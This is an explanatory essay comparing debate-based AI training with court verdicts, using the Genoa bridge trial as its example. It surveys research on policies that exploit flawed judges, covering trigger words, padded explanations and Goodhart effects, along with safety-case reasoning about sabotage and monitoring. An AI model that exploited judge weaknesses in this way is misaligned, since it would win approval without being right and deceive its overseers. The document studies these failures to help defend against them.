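# Debate verdicts as a training signal and trial verdicts as single decisions

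## What a verdict does in a trial and what it does in training

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two AI debaters argue about a question, a judge decides who won, and the training procedure rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and compared it to legal argument, in which experts address judges and juries who know far less than they do. In both courts and AI debates, two sides argue and a third party decides. But a court's verdict settles a case, whereas a verdict in debate training changes the debaters, who then return to the same judge.

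"Verdict" here means the judge's decision on who won a trial or debate. "Judge" covers a court's judge or jury, a human rater, and a language model used in place of a human rater.

### A bridge in court

On 14 August 2018 a 200-metre section of the Morandi motorway bridge in Genoa fell during a rainstorm, killing 43 people. Prosecutors blamed years of neglected maintenance. The defendants, who included former executives of the motorway operator, blamed a construction defect. Hearings began in July 2022. According to Avvenire's *Ponte Morandi, 12 anni all'ex-ad di Autostrade Castellucci* (2026), the court heard 282 witnesses and four court-appointed experts, while 67 lawyers acted for the defendants and 33 for the civil parties. On 16 July 2026, after four hours of deliberation, the court convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. KIRO 7's *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted*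 reports that the court found defects in one of the stay cables and called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". The court was to give its full reasoning within six months. Lawyers for the former chief executive, who was sentenced to 12 years, said they would appeal.

All of that effort went into one decision about one bridge and 57 people. The content of the decision matters because it may send people to prison. Once appeals run out, the decision is also final, and the parties ordinarily cannot litigate the matter again. Under the American form of this rule, which Open Casebook quotes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), a valid final judgment bars a second action on the same claim and binds the parties on issues they have already litigated.

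*Parallels between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* points out that much of American evidence law consists of exceptions to the general rule that relevant evidence is admissible, and that many of these exceptions exist because fact-finders make mistakes. For instance, a court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. These rules govern what evidence the fact-finder sees. Lawyers may learn the right lessons from a verdict, the wrong ones, or none, but no rule of procedure changes them according to who won.

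### The debate game

Now put a similar question to two AI debaters: is this bridge design safe? The game of Irving and colleagues has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question, with whatever drawings and calculations belong to it.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won. The instruction to the judge is in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.
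5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning.

Suppose one debater says the design is safe, and the other says it is unsafe because the stay cables run inside concrete, where inspectors can't see corrosion. The first replies that the design includes sensors along the cables. The second answers that the sensors stop short of the tower top and shows the judge where they end on the drawing. The judge can check this, even if they could never have checked the load calculations. The exchange has followed a single path through a large tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the point that decides the answer.

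Irving and colleagues make the gain precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H be a judge who answers yes or no after a limited (polynomial) amount of work. If a single system offers an answer x to a question q, the judge's approval means "there is an x such that H(q, x) is yes". When an opponent may reply with any y, it means "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) is yes", so the answer has to survive every possible objection. If the number of alternating turns may grow with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge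 who makes no errors, and the paper offers it only as an analogy.

To produce actual debaters, the paper relies on self-play, in which copies of one model play against each other and improve together. AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi this way. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. Unlike the rules of Go, a human judge can be persuaded to pick the wrong winner. Whether the opposing debater can prevent this depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper leaves to experiment.

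### From verdict to weight update

Reinforcement learning, the method behind self-play, is learning from scores. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which together fix how probable each possible reply to a prompt is. The model seen in this way, as a rule for producing answers and arguments, is called a policy. During training the policy writes a reply, something outside the policy gives the reply a score (the reward), and an algorithm shifts the weights a little so that high-scoring replies become more probable. A textbook version of the update is

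θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the set of weights, x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that reply to the prompt. The reward is r, the average reward for comparable replies is b, and η sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction that makes y more probable. The weights move in that direction if the reply scored above average and in the opposite direction if it scored below. Whether y is true can affect the update only through r, which in debate training comes from the verdict.

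*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a verdict becomes r. It describes training a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics. One debater, the proposer, writes a solution, and the other, the critic, attacks it (this and several other papers call them Alice and Bob). A smaller language model reads the question, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times independently on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, and its best strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques, the reward is the verdict.

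A single set of weights plays both parts under different prompts and is updated from both. An episode is one debate played this way, ending in a verdict that serves as the reward. Kenton and colleagues also vary episodes by picking a turn at random, keeping the text before it, and having the policy write several independent versions of that turn.

If the debate were about the bridge instead of mathematics, the policy might write one critique about corrosion in the cables, another about wind loads, and a third that just declares the design a catastrophe, very confidently. The judge evaluates each critique without seeing the others. If the corrosion critique gets the most votes, training makes critiques of that sort a little more likely in every later debate, on any subject. The same would happen with the confident critique if it got the most votes. A lawyer in Genoa could not give several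 versions of a closing speech to the same judges and have them forget each version before hearing the next.

Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, so no verdict binds a later one, and the same question may come up again with the opposite result. The policy carries over from one episode to the next. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues want training to reach an equilibrium in which neither debater could raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy. They distinguish this from a choice of strategy in an individual debate. So a habit that makes a debater lose the argument about the bridge can survive training if it helps the debater win often enough in other debates.

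### What is left when the debate is over

An engineer who asks the finished system about a bridge will normally see no debate. Irving and colleagues say that when the system is in use "it suffices to stop after step 2", the step in which the debaters state their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which presents a paper of the same title, that they keep only the proposer's first response. The critic, the rebuttals and the judge are there only to make the training signal accurate.

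Debate training produces a policy, and the verdicts are a means of training it, though people can also study the transcripts. If a judge in training finds a bridge design unsafe, nobody closes a road, and nobody appeals if the judge is wrong. A mistaken conviction in a trial is an injustice to a particular person even if every other court decides correctly, whereas a mistaken verdict in training only changes the weights very slightly. The resulting policy depends on how all these small changes add up.

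Some designs also use debate after training. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI system does research inside an AI company, further debates evaluate all its answers and actions, and the developer retrains it on the results at regular intervals. Verdicts therefore keep acting as rewards for as long as the system is in use. The sketch also uses debate to check the research papers that the system sends out of its sealed datacentre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true every time. These verdicts are close to a court's, because the company acts on them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise allow that one could sometimes run the full debate during use to catch undesirable behaviour, though their own aim is the trained policy.

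### Who judges thousands of debates

The court in Genoa took four years to decide one case, but a training run needs thousands of verdicts. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) notes that people would not have time to judge every debate. It proposes collecting human verdicts on some debates and using them to train a second model, a reward predictor, to predict what a person would decide. The predictor then judges most of the debates. It can be less capable than the debaters if, as the paper assumes, judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers can test the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person and comparing their verdicts.

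More recent work often skips the imitation step and asks an existing language model for the verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a publicly available model that stayed fixed throughout the run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using a model as the judge because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and no person could read such attempts fast enough. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, which is closer to drafting rules of evidence than to serving on a jury.

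Replacing the human judge with a simulated one adds a second way for a verdict to go wrong. Buhl and colleagues note that human judgement may depart systematically from reality, and that the simulated judge may depart systematically from human judgement. The debaters' rewards depend on the simulated judge, so an argument about a bridge earns a reward if that judge accepts it, even if it would convince no engineer.

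### The legal analogy and its limits

Irving and colleagues briefly discuss legal argument among their reasons for optimism. They call existing adversarial debates between people, particularly legal ones, a useful analogy, and they suggest that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates for machines. They also note that a lawyer has to argue for the client's position, whereas debaters in the 2018 game choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If the bridge design is unsafe, both debaters can say so and compete over who explains it better.

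Experimenters have often given up that freedom. The 2018 paper included a small test with images of handwritten digits that made one player honest and the other a liar, to measure whether honesty wins. In experiments at OpenAI in 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had one person defend the correct answer to a physics puzzle and another defend a clearly worse one. Kenton and colleagues note that two earlier projects that trained language models as debaters, by Radhakrishnan in 2023 and by Arnesen, Rein and Michael in 2024, assigned a debater the wrong answer half the time.

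Brown-Cohen and Kenton's design assigns no answers, so the proposer can give any answer. The critic receives one minus the proposer's reward, so it gains only when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this and liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. A prosecutor might be the closer match, since the critic's job is to attack. The design in the 2018 paper was meant to avoid the forced advocacy of the courtroom. Here it returns for the critic, but not for the proposer, whose answer is the one that gets used.

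Letting a debater choose its side does not remove the incentive created by the reward. Barnes and colleagues illustrate that incentive with a physicist hired to answer questions. If the physicist's pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, the answers will be lazy and incorrect. Debate adds a second physicist, who is paid to find the faults. That helps only if the layperson recognizes a fault when someone points it out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) applies this condition to the whole approach. Irving and colleagues concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Lawyers also make their living by persuading judges, and losing has consequences for them, but no algorithm adjusts them after each case in proportion to the votes. Does optimizing for verdicts push a system towards persuasiveness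 in a way that lawyers' careers only weakly resemble?

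## Judge errors that training tolerates and judge errors that it exploits

A court and a debate trainer both want a judge who is rarely wrong, but two judges who are wrong equally often can have very different effects on training, depending on what causes their mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a judge who loses concentration in one debate out of five, whatever the debate is about, makes random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword, a layout or a confident tone. A debater who learns to produce that feature can cause the mistake.

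A litigant usually has little reason to care about this distinction, because they have one case before one judge and only the chance of a wrong decision matters to them. A systematic error does matter to a party who has a feature that triggers it, such as an accent that jurors distrust, or whose opponent has hired a lawyer who knows the judge's weakness. Even then, the error affects the party in a single case, whereas a policy in training encounters it repeatedly and changes with each verdict.

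### Two judges

Suppose a policy can answer 70% of questions correctly, and a developer has to choose between two judges to train it. Judge X gives the wrong verdict at random in 20% of debates. Judge Y gives the wrong verdict at random in only 1% of debates, but also accepts every transcript that contains a pattern F, whether or not the answer is right. F might be a closing line claiming that the calculation is complete. Before training, one transcript in a thousand contains F.

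With Judge X, the policy's honest effort earns an average reward of

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

If a is the share of questions that the policy answers correctly, the policy's average reward is 0.2 + 0.6a. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.006 to the average reward, so training still favours right answers.

With Judge Y, honest effort earns 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, or more generally 0.01 + 0.98a, which is a stronger incentive to be right than Judge X provides. But a transcript with F earns 1.00 whatever a is, while even a policy that is always right earns only 0.99 without F. Once the policy puts F in every transcript, its reward no longer depends on whether its answers are right.

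Before training, Judge Y's verdicts match the truth about 99% of the time, against 80% for Judge X, so Judge Y is the better choice for deciding a single case. Once F is everywhere, however, Judge Y approves every answer, and its accuracy drops to the share of answers that are right, which is 70% if the policy has not improved. Judge X is therefore better for training. Asking the judge several times, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight votes, averages out random errors but doesn't help against F, because all the votes go the same way.

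A pattern as rare as F, which appears in one answer in a thousand, can still turn up often enough during training to matter. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the policy wrote 256 answers at each training step for up to 500 steps, or 128,000 answers in the longest runs. About 128 of those would contain such a pattern even if training never made it more common.

### When errors only slow learning

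Most of the evidence on imperfect judges comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier serves as the judge, but no opponent argues against the answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a verifier's errors merely slow training down or change where it ends. Their answer depends on one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

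J = (acceptance rate for right answers) − (acceptance rate for wrong answers)

Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to some question. In their simplified model of training, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy has no direction to move in, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues then trained a small language model on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling at about J = 0. The model assumes that the policy sometimes gets the question right, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

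For Judge X, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the theory predicts slower learning but the same final result. Experiments partly support this. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose study is one of 58 surveyed in Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% under clean rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that random reversals at rates up to 20% lowered another Qwen model's score on short programming tasks by less than one percentage point, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of almost three points. All the rewards for a question were reversed together, so a reversal rate of q multiplies the average push on the weights by 1 − 2q. At 20% that factor is 0.6, the same as Judge X's J.

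Random errors can still harm training. When Plesner and colleagues reversed each answer's reward separately at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapsed at 30% reversals, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. The direction of the errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier. So with a limited training budget, Judge X would probably produce a somewhat worse policy than a perfect judge.

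Before training, Judge Y's J is about 0.98, far better than Judge X's, but on transcripts with F it is zero, so measuring J once is not enough. The judge must accept right answers more often than wrong ones on every kind of transcript that the policy produces now or could learn to produce. The comparison must also hold between patterns, so that a wrong answer with F doesn't earn more than a right answer without it. Rad and colleagues allow for acceptance rates that change during training, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment and can't predict whether the policy will move towards F.

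### When the policy can trigger the error

Egashira and colleagues built judges much like Judge Y. They trained two small language models on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program can check the answer exactly. They then added one artificial error at a time to the checker. With an error-free checker, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final level.

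The results were different when the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. With "python", it fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% in the clean run. In the "Certainly" run, the model opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. In the "python" run, it wrote something that looked like computer code, followed by an invented output, and rewarding the word also rewarded this behaviour.

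To predict which of these would happen, Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a trigger had a higher or lower true reward than average before training. Common triggers led to collapse if they went with bad answers and to a plateau if they went with good ones. Rare triggers that went with bad answers usually faded away. So if F tends to come with bad answers, Judge Y is less dangerous than the simple arithmetic suggests. But in another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right number, and halving the accepted range to cover only numbers on one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate but made the final accuracy worse, because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

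Wrongly rejecting good answers does much less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. When the checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. A wrongful rejection trains the policy to avoid the feature that triggered it, which the policy can often do while still giving the right answer. But if the checker rejects every answer on some subject, the policy can learn nothing about it.

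These errors were artificial. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a real language model as the judge, in which 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. Plesner and colleagues also replaced their program tests with language model judges. With a weak judge, the policy's true score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. With a stronger judge, the true score reached 0.871. These were single runs, and Plesner and colleagues caution that the runs don't show which weakness, if any, the policy exploited.

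Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed the weakness directly by training a model to explain why a software access rule had allowed or blocked an action, a task where a program can compute exactly which facts mattered. One of their flawed judges checked only whether the facts in the explanation were sufficient to fix the decision, so irrelevant facts did not lower the score. The model learned to pad its explanations with them, and one late explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered. The flawed judge scored the trained model at 0.940, while the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Random errors in reading the explanations only weakened the learning, and a language model judge in the same series did no harm. The padding reappeared when the team changed models and software, but the size of the damage varied, and they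 tried and failed to explain why.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less trouble from Judge Y. Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from the original model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the known formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, so training doesn't favour an accepted error over an accepted truth. Suppose we train against Judge Y with β = 0.1, and the policy is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the other 30%. On the questions it can answer, the penalty keeps F to about one transcript in 900, because a plain right answer already earns 0.99. On the questions it can't answer, where an outsider would most want a reliable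 judge, F spreads to about 95% of transcripts, because almost nothing else earns a reward. Judge Y would then approve about 98% of all the answers, although only 70% are right.

The formula also treats each question separately, but in practice all questions share one set of weights. Li and colleagues studied the effect of sharing with a tiny model and 64 multiplication questions. Their checker accepted one wrong answer to each question, and they varied how many questions had the same wrong answer. When the checker accepted a wrong answer on only one question, training on the others pushed the model away from it, and the share of wrong answers among accepted ones fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average. The results varied a lot, as one of the ten runs collapsed and the median was slightly below the starting level, but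 with a larger step size the share rose sharply in all ten. Judge Y accepts F on every question, so training on other questions would not push the model away from it.

Whether a policy finds a weakness also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which experimenters planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so little is known about how other models behave.

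A developer can't find the problem by collecting more verdicts from the same judge. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a judge who accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The complete record of training, including every question, answer, verdict and weight, would be the same if all the accepted answers were right. The developer therefore needs an independent check on the answers. Moya and colleagues corrected the training by auditing a sample of accepted answers, which reduced the accepted errors and increased the correct answers. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten repaired most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct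 arithmetic.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their four main claims are that training has made the system good at the debate game, that good play means mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low once the system is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The argument relies on their view that random errors by the judge "should wash out over the course of training". They say systematic errors are the ones to worry about.

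The claim about tolerating errors holds only when stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do little damage. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can be a disaster. With low stakes, developers can rely on online training, the sketch's term for regular retraining during use. If the system starts to behave worse in a new situation, the next round of training can correct it before it does much harm.

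Buhl and colleagues express this as a bound on the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended. Over T decisions the loss is at most of the order

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the share of mistakes that the system still makes after training has settled. Divide by T to get the average loss per decision. The first part becomes ρk/√T, which shrinks as the decisions add up. The second is ρε′, which doesn't shrink. Random errors by the judge should leave ε′ alone if training runs long enough. A systematic error raises it, and no amount of retraining with the same judge brings it down again.

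Buhl and colleagues suppose that the AI system in the sealed datacentre would need to take some number Z of bad actions to sabotage the research. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and one in a thousand is bad, the expected number of bad actions is one, so the company is probably safe if Z is 20. Developers reset the datacentre after each run so that bad actions can't accumulate. Because nobody can predict where the judge will fail, Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining mistake as the most harmful one possible.

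A judge like Y would undermine this calculation. If F spread to 30% of the actions, hundreds of them could be bad in a single run, and the judge would have approved them all. Buhl and colleagues call getting good human judgements one of the hardest parts of their case. As one remedy, they suggest letting debaters block questions on which the debaters expect people to be biased.

A criminal trial is a high-stakes decision. The court's average record doesn't help the former motorway executive who received 12 years in Genoa, and the court can't correct a wrongful conviction by doing better with the next defendant. This is why criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and accept that some guilty people will go free. A training episode is usually low stakes, but if a company acts on a debate's verdict, for example by opening a bridge, the stakes are as high as in court. Buhl and colleagues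 acknowledge that their argument doesn't work in such cases. One error may be too many, so retraining comes too late, and a system might behave well in training but differently when the stakes are high.

### Verdicts as incentives in legal theory

Some legal scholars also value verdicts for their effect on later conduct. Chris William Sanchirico argued in *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001) that trials exist mainly to influence what people do before any dispute arises, and that finding the truth is a means to this end. Louis Kaplow, in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994), analysed accuracy as something that costs money and is worth the spending largely because of the conduct it encourages. On this view, the Genoa verdict matters partly because other motorway operators may now inspect their cables.

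The incentive has the same form as a noisy reward. Suppose an operator who skips an inspection faces a fine s if a court finds it liable. Skipping raises the expected fine by

s × (chance of liability after skipping − chance of liability after inspecting)

The term in brackets is J again, applied to conduct instead of answers. Wrongful findings of liability and wrongful acquittals both reduce J, but a larger fine can make up for the reduction. A court that made random errors at Judge X's rate could therefore still give operators a good reason to inspect, although it would treat a fifth of the parties unjustly.

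Sanchirico's main example is even closer to Judge Y. American courts generally exclude evidence of a defendant's past crimes if its purpose is to show that he acted in character. The usual explanation is that jurors would give it too much weight. Sanchirico argues instead that a verdict based on the defendant's record gives him less reason to obey the law, because the record is the same whether or not he commits a new crime. In an invented example, a jury without the evidence convicts 80% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. With it, the jury convicts 95% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent. If nine out of ten defendants with such records are guilty, the evidence raises the share of correct verdicts from 81% to 91.5%. But committing the crime now raises a defendant's chance of conviction by only 55 percentage points instead of 70, so he has a weaker incentive to obey the law.

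The resemblance is limited because a criminal record is a fact about the past that a defendant can't choose to acquire or drop at trial, whereas a policy can learn to add F to any transcript. Sanchirico and Kaplow also focus mostly on conduct outside the courtroom, such as how an operator maintains a bridge, while a verdict in debate training rewards the answer and the arguments themselves. *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives* is closer to debate training because it examines how legal rules encourage people to create and present evidence, or to forge and destroy it. It also discusses the objection that evidence law should try to influence conduct outside court as well. Another objection, to valuing verdicts only as incentives, is that a defendant is entitled to a correct verdict even if a mistake wouldn't affect anyone's behaviour. This doesn't apply to an ordinary training episode, because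 nobody in it is entitled to a correct verdict.

People respond to the verdicts they expect, so an operator can decide to inspect its bridges after reading about Genoa, without ever being sued. Courts can therefore influence much conduct with few verdicts, provided that people know roughly how courts decide. A policy in debate training changes only through rewards for what it has produced, so the developer has to supply thousands of verdicts. Over that many verdicts, the policy may well discover a pattern that fools the judge one time in a thousand, whereas most operators will never see enough verdicts to find such a pattern in court.

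## How approval and truth come apart as optimization grows

Judge Y became much less accurate during training because the policy increasingly produced transcripts that the judge got wrong. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, now best known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote the original version in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he said that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control.

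Debate training measures the judge's approval, but its goal is truth. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours whatever wins verdicts, and Goodhart drift is the gap between approval and truth that grows as this pressure increases. The gap can grow while the answers are getting better, if approval rises faster. It can also grow because the answers are getting worse, which is a more serious problem with partly different causes.

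### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together. In each, someone has a goal they can't observe directly, so they favour whatever scores well on a proxy. Here the goal is an argument's merit and the proxy is the judge's score.

Regressional Goodhart is a matter of luck. Imagine a judge who grades a hundred critiques of the bridge design in one afternoon, sometimes a little too generously and sometimes a little too harshly. The critique with the highest grade is probably good, but the judge was probably also generous to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when merit and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Counting merit and score from their averages,

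expected merit = score × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error))

If the errors vary as much as the merits do, a critique that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. But critiques with higher scores still tend to be better, so this mechanism can't make merit fall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors tend to be can discount the scores.

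That reassurance depends on the judge's errors following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when errors are normal, but a strong one when very large errors are common enough, so that among the highest-scoring options a higher score can go with a worse result. Suppose the judge grades almost every critique exactly right, but overrates one in a thousand enormously, by amounts unrelated to merit. The top-scoring critique out of 10 then has an expected merit about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The figure is 2.3 out of 100, 1.2 out of 1,000, and about zero out of 10,000, where the top scorer is almost always an overrated critique.

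In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes arguments outside the range in which the judge learned what a good one looks like. In ordinary debates, critiques with more numbers may well be more careful, and a judge may have learned to reward numbers. Training then produces critiques with four hundred numbers, and rewarding numbers no longer picks out the careful ones. The judge's rule may have been a simplification that was close enough in the ordinary range, or the relationship between numbers and care may actually change outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sudden.

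Causal Goodhart arises when the judge relies on a sign that accompanies merit but doesn't cause it. Engineers who have checked their calculations tend to speak confidently, so a judge may do well by trusting confident speakers. If training then makes a debater more confident without making it check anything, its confidence is no longer evidence of merit. Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the sign itself, whereas luck and extremes cause problems even when a developer only picks from existing arguments.

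Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. For example, a debater that has worked out that the judge never opens appendices could put a false load calculation in one. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, which they name after a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Debate training is open to the same problem, because the developer rewards winning verdicts and so reinforces whatever wins them. The result is judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The policy doesn't need to plan this, since the pattern F could spread through Judge Y's transcripts without any debater working out why it succeeds.

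### How to measure optimization pressure

Researchers usually measure the pressure by how far the policy has moved from where it started. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible replies y to a prompt x. If training has changed nothing, every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If the policy used to put F in one transcript out of a thousand and now puts it in every one, each transcript containing F has become a thousand times as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

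A developer can also apply pressure without any training. The policy writes n replies, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, much as a client might choose among n lawyers. This is best-of-n selection, and its KL divergence has an exact formula if there are no ties. Rank every reply the policy could write by the judge's score, and let u be a reply's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single reply is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n has the density n uⁿ⁻¹, so

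KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.40 nats for n = 10, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Generating ten times as many replies adds at most 2.3 nats, so strong pressure of this kind soon requires a very large number of replies.

Gao and colleagues point out a serious weakness in KL divergence as a measure of optimization. Changes that no judge cares about, such as switching from British to American spelling, can raise it a great deal without affecting any verdict, while a smaller change can matter much more. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. They therefore advise against using KL to compare different methods, though it gave them very regular results within one method.

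### Where true quality peaks

Plotting true quality against optimization pressure requires many reliable judgements. Gao and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, couldn't afford enough human ones, so they used a reward model (a language model adapted to output a score) with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of replies to ordinary instructions. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against each small model while tracking the gold score. The small model corresponds to the reward predictor in the 2018 debate proposal, and the gold model to the human judges.

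The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

The starting policy has R = 0. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how much optimization improves true quality at first, and b describes how quickly that improvement turns into a decline.

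Quality peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. Quality returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. Quality returns to its starting level at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL.

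With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, choosing the best of 10 replies raises true quality by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 replies, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000, 0.66 with 60,000, and zero with about 24 million. With a worse judge and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.50 with about 6 replies, and the best of 1,000 is worse than a reply picked at random. For reinforcement learning, a = 1 and b = 0.5 give a gain of 1.00 at a KL of 1 and 1.31 at a KL of 4. The gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL of 7.4, then falls to 0.98 at 25 and to zero at about 55.

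Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

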